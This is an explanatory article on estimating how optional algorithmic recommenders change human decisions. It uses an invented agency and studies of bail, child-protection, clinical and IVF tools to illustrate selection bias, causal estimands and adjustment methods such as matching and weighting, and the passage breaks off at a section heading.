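# Measuring how an optional recommender changes decisions: selection bias and quasi-experimental designs

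## Which effect is being measured when use is optional?

A recommender is an algorithm that gives advice on a case to the person who makes the final decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail may see scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Child protection teams in a Colorado county can look up a score from 1 to 20 before they choose which reported families to investigate. At a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians receive comments from a language model on their diagnosis and treatment plan while they write up the visit. In all these places, the person deciding may disregard the advice and often may also decline to look at it.

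Organisations that pay for an optional recommender want to know whether it improves decisions. Comparing decisions made with and without its advice can mislead, because people don't choose at random when to consult it. If they consult it mostly on cases that baffle them, the advised decisions may be worse than the rest even though the advice helps. Researchers can address this with statistical adjustment, randomised offers or comparisons over time, among other methods. Before using any of them, they have to specify what they are measuring the effect of, on which cases, and on what outcome. For an optional tool, there is more than one sensible choice, and the estimate depends on which one they make.

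### An agency with an optional recommender

In an invented example, an agency's officers approve or refuse 2,000 applications. Half are easy and half are hard, meaning that an officer without advice is more likely to get them wrong. Each application has a right answer that a careful audit could establish. Officers may consult a recommender, which means opening or viewing its recommendation, whether or not they follow it. Consulting raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy applications and by 10 on hard ones.

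| Applications | Number | Right without advice | Right with advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) | +5 points |
| Hard | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 700 (70%) | +10 points |
| All | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 1,650 (82.5%) | +7.5 points |

No real agency could fill in this table from its own files, because each row compares the same applications under two conditions and an officer decides each application only once.

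Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. For a given application, let Y(1) equal 1 if the officer would decide correctly after consulting and 0 if not, and let Y(0) record the same thing for a decision without advice. The effect of the advice on that application is Y(1) − Y(0). It is +1 where advice corrects a decision that would have been wrong, −1 where it leads to a wrong decision that would otherwise have been right, and 0 where it makes no difference. Researchers can observe only Y(1) if the officer consults and only Y(0) if the officer does not, so they cannot calculate the effect for a single case. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which goes back to a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. Researchers can hope to estimate an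 average effect by finding unadvised cases similar enough to the advised ones to show how those would have turned out without advice.

### Offering, consulting and following

An organisation offers a recommender by making it available. A person consults it by looking at the recommendation, and follows it by deciding as it recommends. These events do not always occur together, as a trial of the Colorado tool shows. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 4,681 children. Teams could see the risk score for a random set of households and got a blank screen for the others. Managers encouraged the teams to look but did not require it. Teams wrote the score into their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could have seen it, and probably looked more often than that. For 11% of the children in the intervention group, the team tried to open the score but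 a temporary fault prevented it. These children counted as having the offer although their teams could not consult the score, and their outcomes resembled the control group's.

Advice may improve decisions even when people don't follow it. Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it, and the total number of investigations did not rise. Yet a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and admissions for injury fell by 21%, though the second estimate is less certain (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' discussion notes that a quick summary of family history may have freed workers to think about the current allegation.

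Software often logs whether a user accepted or overrode a recommendation, but the difference in accuracy between followed and ignored advice does not measure the tool's effect. A classification in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows why. It sorts decisions by what the person would do with the recommendation hidden and with it shown. An always aligned decision matches the recommendation in both conditions, and a never aligned decision matches it in neither. A yielding decision matches only when the recommendation is shown, and a contrarian decision matches only when it is hidden.

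Suppose the officers consult on all 1,000 hard applications, and the decisions divide like this:

| Class | Applications | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| Never aligned | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Yielding | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All hard applications | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |

In the logs, officers followed the advice on 800 applications and were right on 600 of them (75%), and ignored it on 200 and were right on 100 (50%). The gap is 25 points, but the true effect is 10. All of the gain comes from the 100 decisions in which officers yielded to the advice, which an analyst cannot distinguish in the logs from the 700 that would have matched it anyway.

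The gap can even have the wrong sign. If the recommender is wrong on all 200 never aligned applications and right on only 400 of the 700 always aligned ones, officers score 100% where they ignored the advice and 62.5% where they followed it, even though the advice still raised overall accuracy from 60% to 70%.

The officers saw the advice in both groups, so the comparison includes no unadvised decisions. With only two options, accuracy among followed cases is the recommender's own accuracy on those cases, and accuracy among ignored cases is its error rate on those cases. A trainer can use these figures to help assess how well officers sort good advice from bad, but a buyer cannot use them to learn what the officers would have decided alone.

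### Three effects and the decisions they inform

The average effect over all cases (the average treatment effect) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across every application, whether or not an officer consulted the recommender. In the agency it is +7.5 points. The effect on consulted cases (the average treatment effect on the treated) is the mean of the same difference over only the applications where officers did consult it. The effect of offering (the intention-to-treat effect) is the change caused by making the recommender available, whether or not officers use it.

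The average effect over all cases and the average effect over consulted cases describe different populations, which is why Greifer and Stuart (2021), in *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies*, want researchers to choose their target explicitly. The effect of offering the recommender differs in another way, because the intervention is the offer rather than the use. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) illustrates this with a programme for mothers. One can ask how much infants would weigh at three months if every mother were offered a place, compared with none being offered one, or how much they would weigh if every mother attended, compared with none attending. The answers will generally differ when some mothers do not attend.

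Simple arithmetic connects the effects. Let p be the share of applications on which officers consult, and assume that the recommender changes nothing on an application where nobody opens it. Then:

- average effect over all cases = p × (effect on consulted cases) + (1 − p) × (effect on unconsulted cases)
- effect of offering = p × (effect on consulted cases)

In the extreme scenario where officers consult the recommender on every hard application and no easy one, the effect on consulted cases is +10 points and the effect of offering the recommender is +5 points, or 100 more right decisions out of 2,000. If they consult it only on the easy applications, the effects are +5 and +2.5 points. The recommender and its average effect over all cases, +7.5 points, are the same in both scenarios.

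An agency deciding whether to buy the tool for voluntary use needs to know the effect of offering it, because the benefit depends on how its officers actually use it. Grimon and Mills call this the policy-relevant effect in their setting for that reason. Here the agency would weigh 100 extra correct decisions against the price.

The average effect over all cases is the relevant figure for deciding whether to make consultation compulsory. If the tool is already in place, the relevant figure is the further gain from applications that officers now decide without it. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends the effect on the untreated for planning an expansion to current non-users. In the version where officers consult only on hard applications, compulsion would add 2.5 points, or 50 right decisions, and require 1,000 more consultations. Even that gain is probably optimistic for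 a real workplace. An officer required to open a recommendation may click past it, in which case the gain from voluntary reading is a poor guide to the gain from forced reading.

The effect on cases where officers consult an optional tool is relevant to whether the agency should keep the tool as it is. If the advice does harm in those cases, the agency should withdraw the tool or retrain the staff. If it helps, the current users have a reason to keep it, but this doesn't show whether optional use is better than compulsory use. That depends on how the advice would affect the cases where officers don't consult it.

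Advice on one decision can affect later ones, which would break the assumption behind the arithmetic. Officers may learn from the advice and decide better on their own afterwards, or come to rely on it and decide worse without it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define the effect of deploying an algorithm everywhere as the difference between a person having had advice on every decision so far and never having had any. They distinguish this from the effect of seeing advice for the first time. Of the 274 randomised trials and similar experiments they reviewed, only 51 examined whether effects changed or lingered with repeated exposure. The invented agency has no such carry-over, so its gains stay at 5 and 10 points however often an officer consults the recommender.

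### A changed decision, a better decision, a better result

Advice can change people's decisions without making them more accurate. If it corrected 100 wrong decisions on the hard applications and made 100 correct ones wrong, it would change 200 decisions and leave accuracy at 60%.

In the Wisconsin bail hearings, an algorithm's recommendations appear to have changed a judge's decisions without clearly improving them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that showed the judge the recommendation, either cash bail or release without a deposit, in a random subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and about 75.5% when it was shown, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Accuracy was measured by comparing each decision with what the person would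 have done if released without a deposit. Cash bail counted as an error if the person would have appeared in court and stayed out of trouble, and release counted as an error if the person would have missed court or got into trouble. Courts never observe the first kind of error directly, so measuring it requires its own methods. The recommendations brought no significant improvement in accuracy, though counting only changed decisions would have made them look successful. The data were interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the result as an illustration of their method.

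A second distinction is between a tool's effect on decisions and its effect on outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an early study of the Nairobi tool, covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, also measured patient outcomes. The study randomised 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who run most consultations there, to work with or without the tool, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o. Expert reviewers again preferred the assisted decisions, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and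 clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect.

Some of the benefit may have been lost because clinicians did not always follow the tool's advice. Among 1,000 of its most serious alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The rest may have been lost because better decisions did not always improve patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but their interval is wider than that suggests. It runs from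 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, in a population where about 20 per 1,000 fail anyway.

The trial also estimates only the effect of offering the tool. The advice appeared automatically, but nobody enforced its use, and Agweyu and colleagues say they tested it under routine conditions rather than under compulsion.

### Who chooses: case, person or organisation

In Colorado, the team chose case by case whether to look at the score. Elsewhere, one person may decide for all their cases, such as a radiologist who never switches the image reader on, or an organisation may decide for all its staff. Grimon and Mills note that some US states have held back from adopting child protection algorithms because of concerns about bias.

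The level at which people choose whether to use the recommender determines what else differs between advised and unadvised decisions. When one officer consults it on only some applications, the officer's skill is the same in both groups but the applications differ. When some officers consult it regularly and others never do, the officers differ too, and those who consult it might be the most able or the least confident. Organisations that adopt it early may have more money, better records or a different kind of work.

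Experimenters must also choose what to randomise. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 189 of the 274 trials assigned advice by decision-maker, 52 by individual decision and 11 by cluster of decision-makers. Comparing clusters with and without access measures the effect of offering the tool, including what people learn from colleagues who have it. Comparing cases within one officer's caseload can come closer to the effect on consulted cases, provided that advice on one application does not influence the decision on the next. In the invented agency, every officer already has access to the recommender, so the only choice left is whether an officer consults it on a given application.

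## How do case difficulty and sector distort the comparison?

Suppose the agency's officers decide 1,000 easy applications and 1,000 hard ones, and consult the recommender on 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Hard applications then make up 800 of the 1,000 decisions made with advice and 200 of the 1,000 made without it. The agency audits every decision and sorts the results by whether the officer opened the recommendation.

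| Applications | Easy, right | Hard, right | All, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | 190 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Not consulted | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 840 of 1,000 | 84% |

The naive comparison is the average outcome of consulted cases minus that of unconsulted cases, with no correction. Here it is −9 points, even though the recommender made officers more accurate on both easy and hard applications. A manager with only these accuracy figures might conclude that the recommender causes nine extra mistakes in every hundred consultations.

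### Splitting the naive comparison in two

The manager doesn't know how often the officers would have been right on the consulted applications if they had not consulted. We know this only because the agency is invented. They would have got 180 of the 200 easy applications and 480 of the 800 hard ones right, or 66% overall. Advice raised that to 75%, so the effect on consulted cases is +9 points. Without advice, accuracy on these applications would still have been 18 points below the 84% that officers achieved on the others. This difference of −18 points is the selection bias, the part of the naive comparison that would remain if the recommender had no effect.

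The split holds for any data. Write E[Y(0) | consulted] for the average unadvised outcome across the consulted cases, and similarly for the other combinations. The naive comparison is

E[Y(1) | consulted] − E[Y(0) | not consulted].

Subtracting E[Y(0) | consulted] and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

- effect on consulted cases = E[Y(1) | consulted] − E[Y(0) | consulted]
- selection bias = E[Y(0) | consulted] − E[Y(0) | not consulted]
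- naive comparison = effect on consulted cases + selection bias

or, in the agency, −9 = 9 − 18. If a coin toss decided which applications got a consultation, the two groups would have the same unadvised accuracy on average and the bias would disappear.

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on econometrics, derives this identity by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In the 2005 National Health Interview Survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The hospital group reported worse health, probably because sick people go to hospital rather than because hospitals make people ill. The resulting bias may be large enough to hide a real benefit. The gap is nearly 59 times its standard error, so it is too large to be sampling error. More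 data, whether from a larger survey or another year of an agency's logs, would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

The agency's bias of −18 has a simple source. Hard applications make up 80% of the consulted group and 20% of the unconsulted group, a gap of 60 points. Officers without advice are 30 points less accurate on hard applications than on easy ones. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 30 = 18. In general, with two levels of difficulty,

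selection bias = (share of hard cases among consulted − share among unconsulted) × (unadvised accuracy on hard cases − unadvised accuracy on easy cases).

The formula assumes that, within each difficulty level, officers would have done equally well without advice on the applications they consulted on and the ones they didn't. If they also choose to consult on the trickiest of the hard applications, the true bias is larger than the formula gives.

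The recommender's benefit doesn't appear in the formula at all. An agency that bought a better tool would therefore have the same bias as before, as long as its officers went on consulting in the same pattern. What matters is how strongly they select, and moderate selection is enough to do serious damage:

| Consulted, easy | Consulted, hard | Effect on consulted cases | Selection bias | Naive comparison |
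|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +6 | +18 | +24 |
| 50% | 50% | +7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 60% | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| 20% | 80% | +9 | −18 | −9 |
| 0% | 100% | +10 | −30 | −20 |

The naive comparison turns negative once officers consult the tool on more than about 64% of hard applications and less than 36% of easy ones. If they consult it more often on easy applications, the comparison overstates its effect, and a tool that adds 6 points appears to add 24.

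### Do people consult more on difficult cases?

People mostly use an optional recommender for harder cases, although much of the evidence is what they recall about their own habits. In the Nairobi clinics described earlier, clinicians at first had to press a button to call up their tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians pressed it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, or 21.7%. In interviews, staff described using the tool mainly for challenging or unclear cases and skipping it when a case looked familiar, but 18 of those interviewed relied on it across many tasks and only 6 kept it for complex or ambiguous cases. The logs recorded the clinic, the date and the type of request but not the difficulty of the case, so nobody could use them to work out how much harder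 the visits with the tool were than those without it.

Doctors elsewhere give similar accounts. Swedish physicians who use chatbots without their employer's approval mention using them for unusual, complicated and hard-to-diagnose cases, according to *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports that German trainees in general practice most often use AI to explore possible diagnoses when a case is ambiguous. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 26.8% of the clinicians with AI experience in one arm of the study and 43.2% in the other said they used such tools rarely, and only for specific patients with difficult cases. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* were open to help with their reasoning only when they regarded a patient as complex, but some also liked having AI confirm a routine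 decision that already followed the guidelines.

Experiments can measure the tendency. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people online to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a rule of thumb for one crop that made good predictions fairly easy, but had to work out a rule themselves for the other. Each round, they could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI was as accurate as possible on both crops, they delegated 46% to 52% of the easy predictions and 71% to 78% of the complex ones.

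If selection were that strong in the invented agency, it would bias the naive comparison by about −6 to −10 points. The recommender's effect on consulted cases is about +8 points, so the comparison would show a difference of between −2 and +2, and the manager would probably conclude that the recommender does nothing.

Findings about delegation apply only roughly to consultation. Erlei and colleagues' participants accepted the AI's prediction without seeing it first. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared delegation and advice on the same six scenarios and found that people declined AI more often when it would act for them than when it would only advise them. People may therefore consult AI on many cases that they wouldn't delegate to it.

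### Sector

A case's sector is the industry, department, site or field it comes from. Differences between sectors can bias the comparison even if the recommender is useless and difficulty doesn't bias the comparison within each sector. Suppose the agency's 2,000 applications are split equally between retail and construction. Officers are right on 85% of retail applications and 65% of construction applications, with or without advice. They consult the recommender on 70% of retail applications, perhaps because those files are already on the system, and on 30% of construction applications.

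| Applications | Retail, right | Construction, right | All, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | 595 of 700 | 195 of 300 | 790 of 1,000 | 79% |
| Not consulted | 255 of 300 | 455 of 700 | 710 of 1,000 | 71% |

The naive comparison gives a difference of +8 points, but the true effect is zero. The formula for difficulty also applies here. Multiplying the 40-point gap in the share of retail applications by the 20-point gap in accuracy gives the 8 points.

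Difficulty and sector are both confounders: they influence both whether an officer consults the recommender and how the decision turns out. In these examples, they bias the comparison in opposite directions. If both were present in one agency and their biases added up, the total bias would be −10. An analyst who corrected for sector alone would be left with a bias of −18, which is further from the truth than making no correction.

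Use of decision aids can differ widely between fields. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* reports that 28% of clinicians routinely used an aid for choosing diabetes drugs, while 80.6% routinely used a similar aid for statins. Clinicians considered the diabetes aid somewhat irrelevant and not based on evidence. Demand also varies with the kind of question. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decision problems from a set of thirty and asked whether they would rather discuss the current one with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. Participants wanted to discuss the current problem more often when it had a correct answer or took people longer, and less often when it was moral or strategic. A department that handles mostly factual questions would therefore probably consult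 a recommender more than one that handles mostly ethical questions, even if their staff were equally good.

Sectors also differ in their base rates, or how often each answer is right. An officer who approves every application is right 95% of the time in a sector where 95% deserve approval, but only 50% of the time where half do. Base rates also change the value of the recommender's advice. If a recommender flags 90% of bad applications and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, then among 1,000 applications with 50 bad ones, it flags 45 bad and 95 good, so only about a third of its warnings are correct. With 500 bad ones, it flags 450 bad and 50 good, so 90% of its warnings are correct.

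The tool may work less well in some places than in others. Clinicians in Nairobi told Obong'o and colleagues that the language model sometimes suggested drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or treatment that departed from the national protocol, and that it had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. This poor fit reduces both the actual effect of the advice and people's willingness to seek it. The average effect on consulted cases then depends on which sectors the consultations came from, so an agency with a different mix shouldn't expect the same figure.

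Differences in how sectors record outcomes can also distort the comparison. Suppose officers are right on 75% of applications in both retail and construction, and the recommender is still useless. Auditors catch every mistake in construction but only half of those in retail, so recorded accuracy is 75% in construction and 87.5% in retail. With the same consultation rates as before, the naive comparison gives +5 points. The whole gap comes from the auditing, since neither the tool nor the sector made any difference to the decisions.

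Decisions can determine which outcomes anyone sees, because an agency that refuses an application never learns how an approval would have gone. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. A department that refuses more applications therefore has fewer visible mistakes of one type, and a recommender that makes officers stricter may appear to reduce errors when it only leaves them undiscovered.

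### Skill, workload and trust

Differences between officers can bias the comparison in the same way. If weaker officers consult more, consulted cases will have lower unadvised accuracy and the bias will be negative, but it will be positive if the most enthusiastic and capable officers are the first to use a new tool.

For some tools, use depends far more on the person than on the case. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined an optional AI tool that writes cover letters for workers bidding for jobs online. Among workers who had tried it, 47.1% used it for fewer than 10% of their bids and 25.9% used it for more than 90%. Comparing assisted and unassisted letters on that platform therefore largely means comparing two groups of workers.

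In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, when the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, participants who predicted better than the AI handed over only 10% to 20% of their predictions for that crop, while those who predicted worse handed over about 55%. The people who kept their own predictions were therefore better forecasters to begin with.

Workload could bias the comparison in either direction. Some of the Nairobi staff (9) felt that the tool lengthened consultations because they had to enter more detail and wait for a reply. Others (13) said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague. A rushed clinician might therefore consult the tool less or more, and is presumably also more likely to make mistakes. Use also rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the eight months, so consulted visits came disproportionately from the later months, and the tool's effect would be mixed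 up with the effects of anything else that changed at the clinics over that time. One clinician credited the tool with an improvement in patient satisfaction scores, which did rise by about three points, but a general trend could have produced the same rise.

People's trust in an algorithm affects whether they use it, and that trust may have little to do with the case in hand. In Erlei and colleagues' study, participants handed over fewer predictions for the easy crop when the AI made errors on the other crop, although its predictions for the easy crop were as good as possible in both conditions. The share fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the task and from 52% to 41% in another. Trust by itself does not bias the estimate for consulted cases if trusting and sceptical people would do equally well without advice. That condition often fails, because the decision to consult depends on people's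 confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports two studies in which this kind of selection appears to have reversed a result. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, and the advice increased their self-confidence. In the other, 200 people planned four events each, such as a work retreat, and could choose whether to ask for advice. They asked on 81% of occasions, more often when they had confidence in the AI and less often when they had confidence in themselves. Those who declined advice finished with more confidence in their own planning, even after the researchers allowed for their initial confidence, so this study alone would suggest that taking advice lowers self-confidence.

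### Selection on gains

Selection on gains occurs when people consult the recommender more often, or less often, on the cases where it would help most. This happens at the agency because officers consult mainly on hard applications, where advice adds 10 points, compared with 5 on the others. The average effect is therefore +9 points on consulted applications, +6 on unconsulted ones and +7.5 overall.

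This problem is separate from selection bias, which concerns how well officers would do without advice. If easy and hard applications had the same unadvised accuracy but still gained 5 and 10 points from advice, there would be no selection bias, and the naive comparison would be +9, the effect on consulted cases. It would still mislead an agency that wanted to make consultation compulsory, because the applications added by compulsion would gain only 6 points on average. For that purpose, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a counterpart of the identity, in which the naive comparison also equals the effect on unconsulted cases plus the gap in advised accuracy between the two groups. In the agency example, officers with advice would be right on 75% of the consulted applications and 90% of the others, so the naive comparison is 6 − 15 = −9 points.

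Selection on gains has a simple measure. Let D equal 1 when an officer consults on an application and 0 otherwise, and let τ be the effect that advice would have on it. With p again the share of applications on which officers consult,

effect of offering = p × (average effect over all cases) + Cov(D, τ).

The covariance is positive when officers consult more where advice helps more. If the agency's officers consulted on a random half of the applications, offering the recommender would add 3.75 points, or 75 right decisions. Because they consult more often on hard applications, it adds 4.5 points, or 90 right decisions, and the covariance accounts for the extra 15. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) uses this covariance to help explain differences between groups. Two offices with equally good staff, the same recommender, the same average benefit from it and the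 same rate of use could still differ in how many decisions they get right, because one office's officers are better at choosing when to consult it.

Economists would generally expect the covariance to be positive. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), workers adopt an AI tool when it supplies what is scarce for them in their particular job, so the same tool may be valuable to one worker and irrelevant to another. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives this some support. They recorded whether participants wanted a conversation but almost always assigned conversations at random, so they could also observe people who got one they hadn't asked for. Participants later rated the conversations they had wanted as more useful. A rating is weaker evidence than a measured improvement, though, and people may be kinder to something they chose.

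People can only select on gains if they have some idea of what the gains are. Erlei and colleagues' participants seemed to know when they could beat a flawed AI on the easy crop, where they had a rule to go by. They did not seem to know this on the complex crop, where everyone delegated fewer predictions to the AI when it made systematic errors, including people whose own predictions were worse than the AI's. Obong'o and colleagues similarly worry that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help they need. They recommend against relying on clinicians to request advice, and the next version used in the clinics no longer did so.

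The covariance can also be negative if a tool is weakest on the cases where people most want it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations scored better than the clinicians' actual decisions on an estimate that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. The advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those where reasonable treatments varied widely. In earlier research, clinicians had said that complex cases were where they wanted support.

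Yet weak advice doesn't necessarily mean a small gain. Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases. Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%, but physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one instead, and some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the trial leaves open whether advice helps in such cases. But the results suggest that a recommender's accuracy doesn't reliably predict where consulting it helps.

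### When only one group of clinicians uses the tool

Sometimes use of the tool coincides completely with another difference, and no amount of data on the cases can separate their effects. This happened in *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of fertility treatment at Peking University Third Hospital. Gonadotropins are hormones that stimulate the ovaries to produce eggs for IVF. Doctors have to choose the starting dose carefully, because too little may yield too few eggs and too much risks a dangerous overreaction. A tool called POvaStim recommends a dose based on the patient's age, hormone levels and other measurements.

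Xu and colleagues studied 145 treatment cycles in which clinicians used the tool and 4,877 in which clinicians relied on their own judgement. For each cycle, they calculated a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a clinician used the tool, given the patient's recorded body weight, ovarian reserve score and brand of hormone. They were able to pair 119 of the 145 assisted cycles with an unassisted cycle that had a similar propensity score.

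| Outcome | With the tool | Without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 67 of 119 (56.3%) | 76 of 119 (63.9%) | −7.6 points (−20.0 to +4.8) |
| Live birth | 59 of 119 (49.6%) | 60 of 119 (50.4%) | −0.8 points (−13.5 to +11.9) |

The intervals are wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm. A much larger study would have had the same basic problem, because one group of clinicians used the tool and a different group did not. Xu and colleagues describe use of the tool as "completely confounded" with clinician group. The department had already divided the work between the two groups, and staff understood them to differ in experience, though nobody had recorded by how much. Matching made the patients similar in weight and ovarian reserve but could not account for differences between the clinicians.

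If the live birth rate is roughly 50% in each group, three explanations fit the data. The clinicians may have been equally good and the tool may have done nothing. The clinicians who used the tool might instead have achieved 45% without it, in which case it added 5 points, or 55%, in which case it lowered their rate by 5 points. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how those clinicians perform without the tool, and the study contains no cycles that show this.

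The difference in doses is ambiguous in the same way. Starting doses averaged 27.4 units a day higher with the tool. When Xu and colleagues later ran the tool on the patients treated without it, its average recommendation was almost exactly the same as for the other group, 216.4 units. Clinicians with the tool exceeded its recommendation by an average of 10.5 units, largely because they were told to round up, while clinicians without it prescribed an average of 16.9 units less than it would have recommended. Those lower doses might be due to the absence of advice, or those particular clinicians might always have prescribed that way.

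Xu and colleagues conclude that a future study should vary the use of the tool among clinicians of similar experience, ideally in a randomised trial where experienced and less experienced clinicians each work both with and without it.

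## How far can adjusting for recorded differences correct the comparison?

If people decide some cases with advice and others without it, an analyst can try to correct the naive comparison by comparing similar cases. The agency's officers consult on 20% of easy applications and 80% of hard ones, which is why the naive comparison came out at −9 points. If the files show which applications are hard, the analyst can compare decisions made with and without advice separately for easy and hard applications.

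| Applications | Right with advice | Right without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | +5 points |
| Hard | 560 of 800 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | +10 points |

This method is called stratification. The analyst then averages the two differences, with weights that depend on which cases the question covers. Half of all applications are easy, so equal weights give +7.5 points, the average effect over all cases. Of the consulted applications, 200 are easy and 800 are hard, so weighting by those numbers gives +9 points, the average effect on consulted cases.

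### Matching, regression and weighting

Stratification becomes impractical when the files record many characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 strata. The agency would have an average of about two applications per stratum, and many strata would lack either applications decided with the recommender or applications decided without it.

Matching pairs each consulted case with an unconsulted one that resembles it. The agency has 800 consulted hard applications but only 200 unconsulted ones. If the analyst uses each unconsulted application once, only 400 pairs are possible, half easy and half hard, and the estimated effect is +7.5 points. Analysts usually want the effect on consulted cases, which is +9 points. They can estimate this by reusing unconsulted applications, but each hard one is then matched to four consulted ones, so a few unusual decisions can sway the result.

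Regression fits an equation such as

accuracy = a + b × consulted + c × hard,

where b is the estimated effect of consulting. The equation assumes that advice adds the same amount on easy and hard applications. If it doesn't, b is an average of the separate effects in which each group counts in proportion to its size times p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group on which officers consult. At the agency, 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2, so the two groups count equally and b is +7.5. If officers consulted on 50% of hard applications instead of 80%, b would be +8.0. That is neither the average effect over all cases (+7.5) nor the effect on consulted cases (+8.6).

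The propensity score condenses many characteristics into one number, the estimated chance of consulting the recommender. The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that if adjusting for all the characteristics would remove the bias, adjusting for the true score alone would too. In the agency, the score is 0.2 for easy applications and 0.8 for hard ones.

Inverse probability weighting uses the score to make each group resemble the whole caseload. If the score is e, a consulted case gets a weight of 1/e and an unconsulted case gets 1/(1 − e). The 190 right decisions on consulted easy applications then count five times each, and the 560 on consulted hard applications count 1.25 times each. The weighted total is 950 + 700 = 1,650 right decisions out of 2,000, or 82.5%. For decisions without advice, the same method gives 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%. Both match the true totals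 for the whole caseload.

Weighting makes the estimate unstable when some scores are close to 0 or 1. If officers consulted on 99% of hard applications, the 10 unconsulted ones would count 100 times each, and one different decision among them would move the estimate by 5 points. Analysts sometimes drop cases with extreme scores, which is called trimming.

Overlap weighting avoids the problem by giving consulted cases a weight of 1 − e and unconsulted cases a weight of e, where e is the estimated probability of consulting. Cases on which people almost always or almost never consult count for little, and cases on which they are about as likely to consult as not count for most. The estimate is more stable but describes a different population. Suppose officers consult on 20% of easy applications and 98% of hard ones. Overlap weighting gives +5.5 points, although the average effect is +7.5 over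 all cases and +9.2 over consulted cases. All three are correct for the cases they describe, but an agency that took +5.5 as the benefit to its current users would underestimate that benefit.

Newer methods such as energy balancing and kernel optimal matching use weights chosen directly to make the two groups' recorded characteristics similar. *Benchmarking covariates balancing methods, a simulation study* (Peyrot, Porcher and Petit, 2024) compares these two with inverse probability weighting. The newer methods can help if the analyst has a poor model of who consults the recommender, but they can't balance a characteristic that nobody recorded.

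### Two conditions

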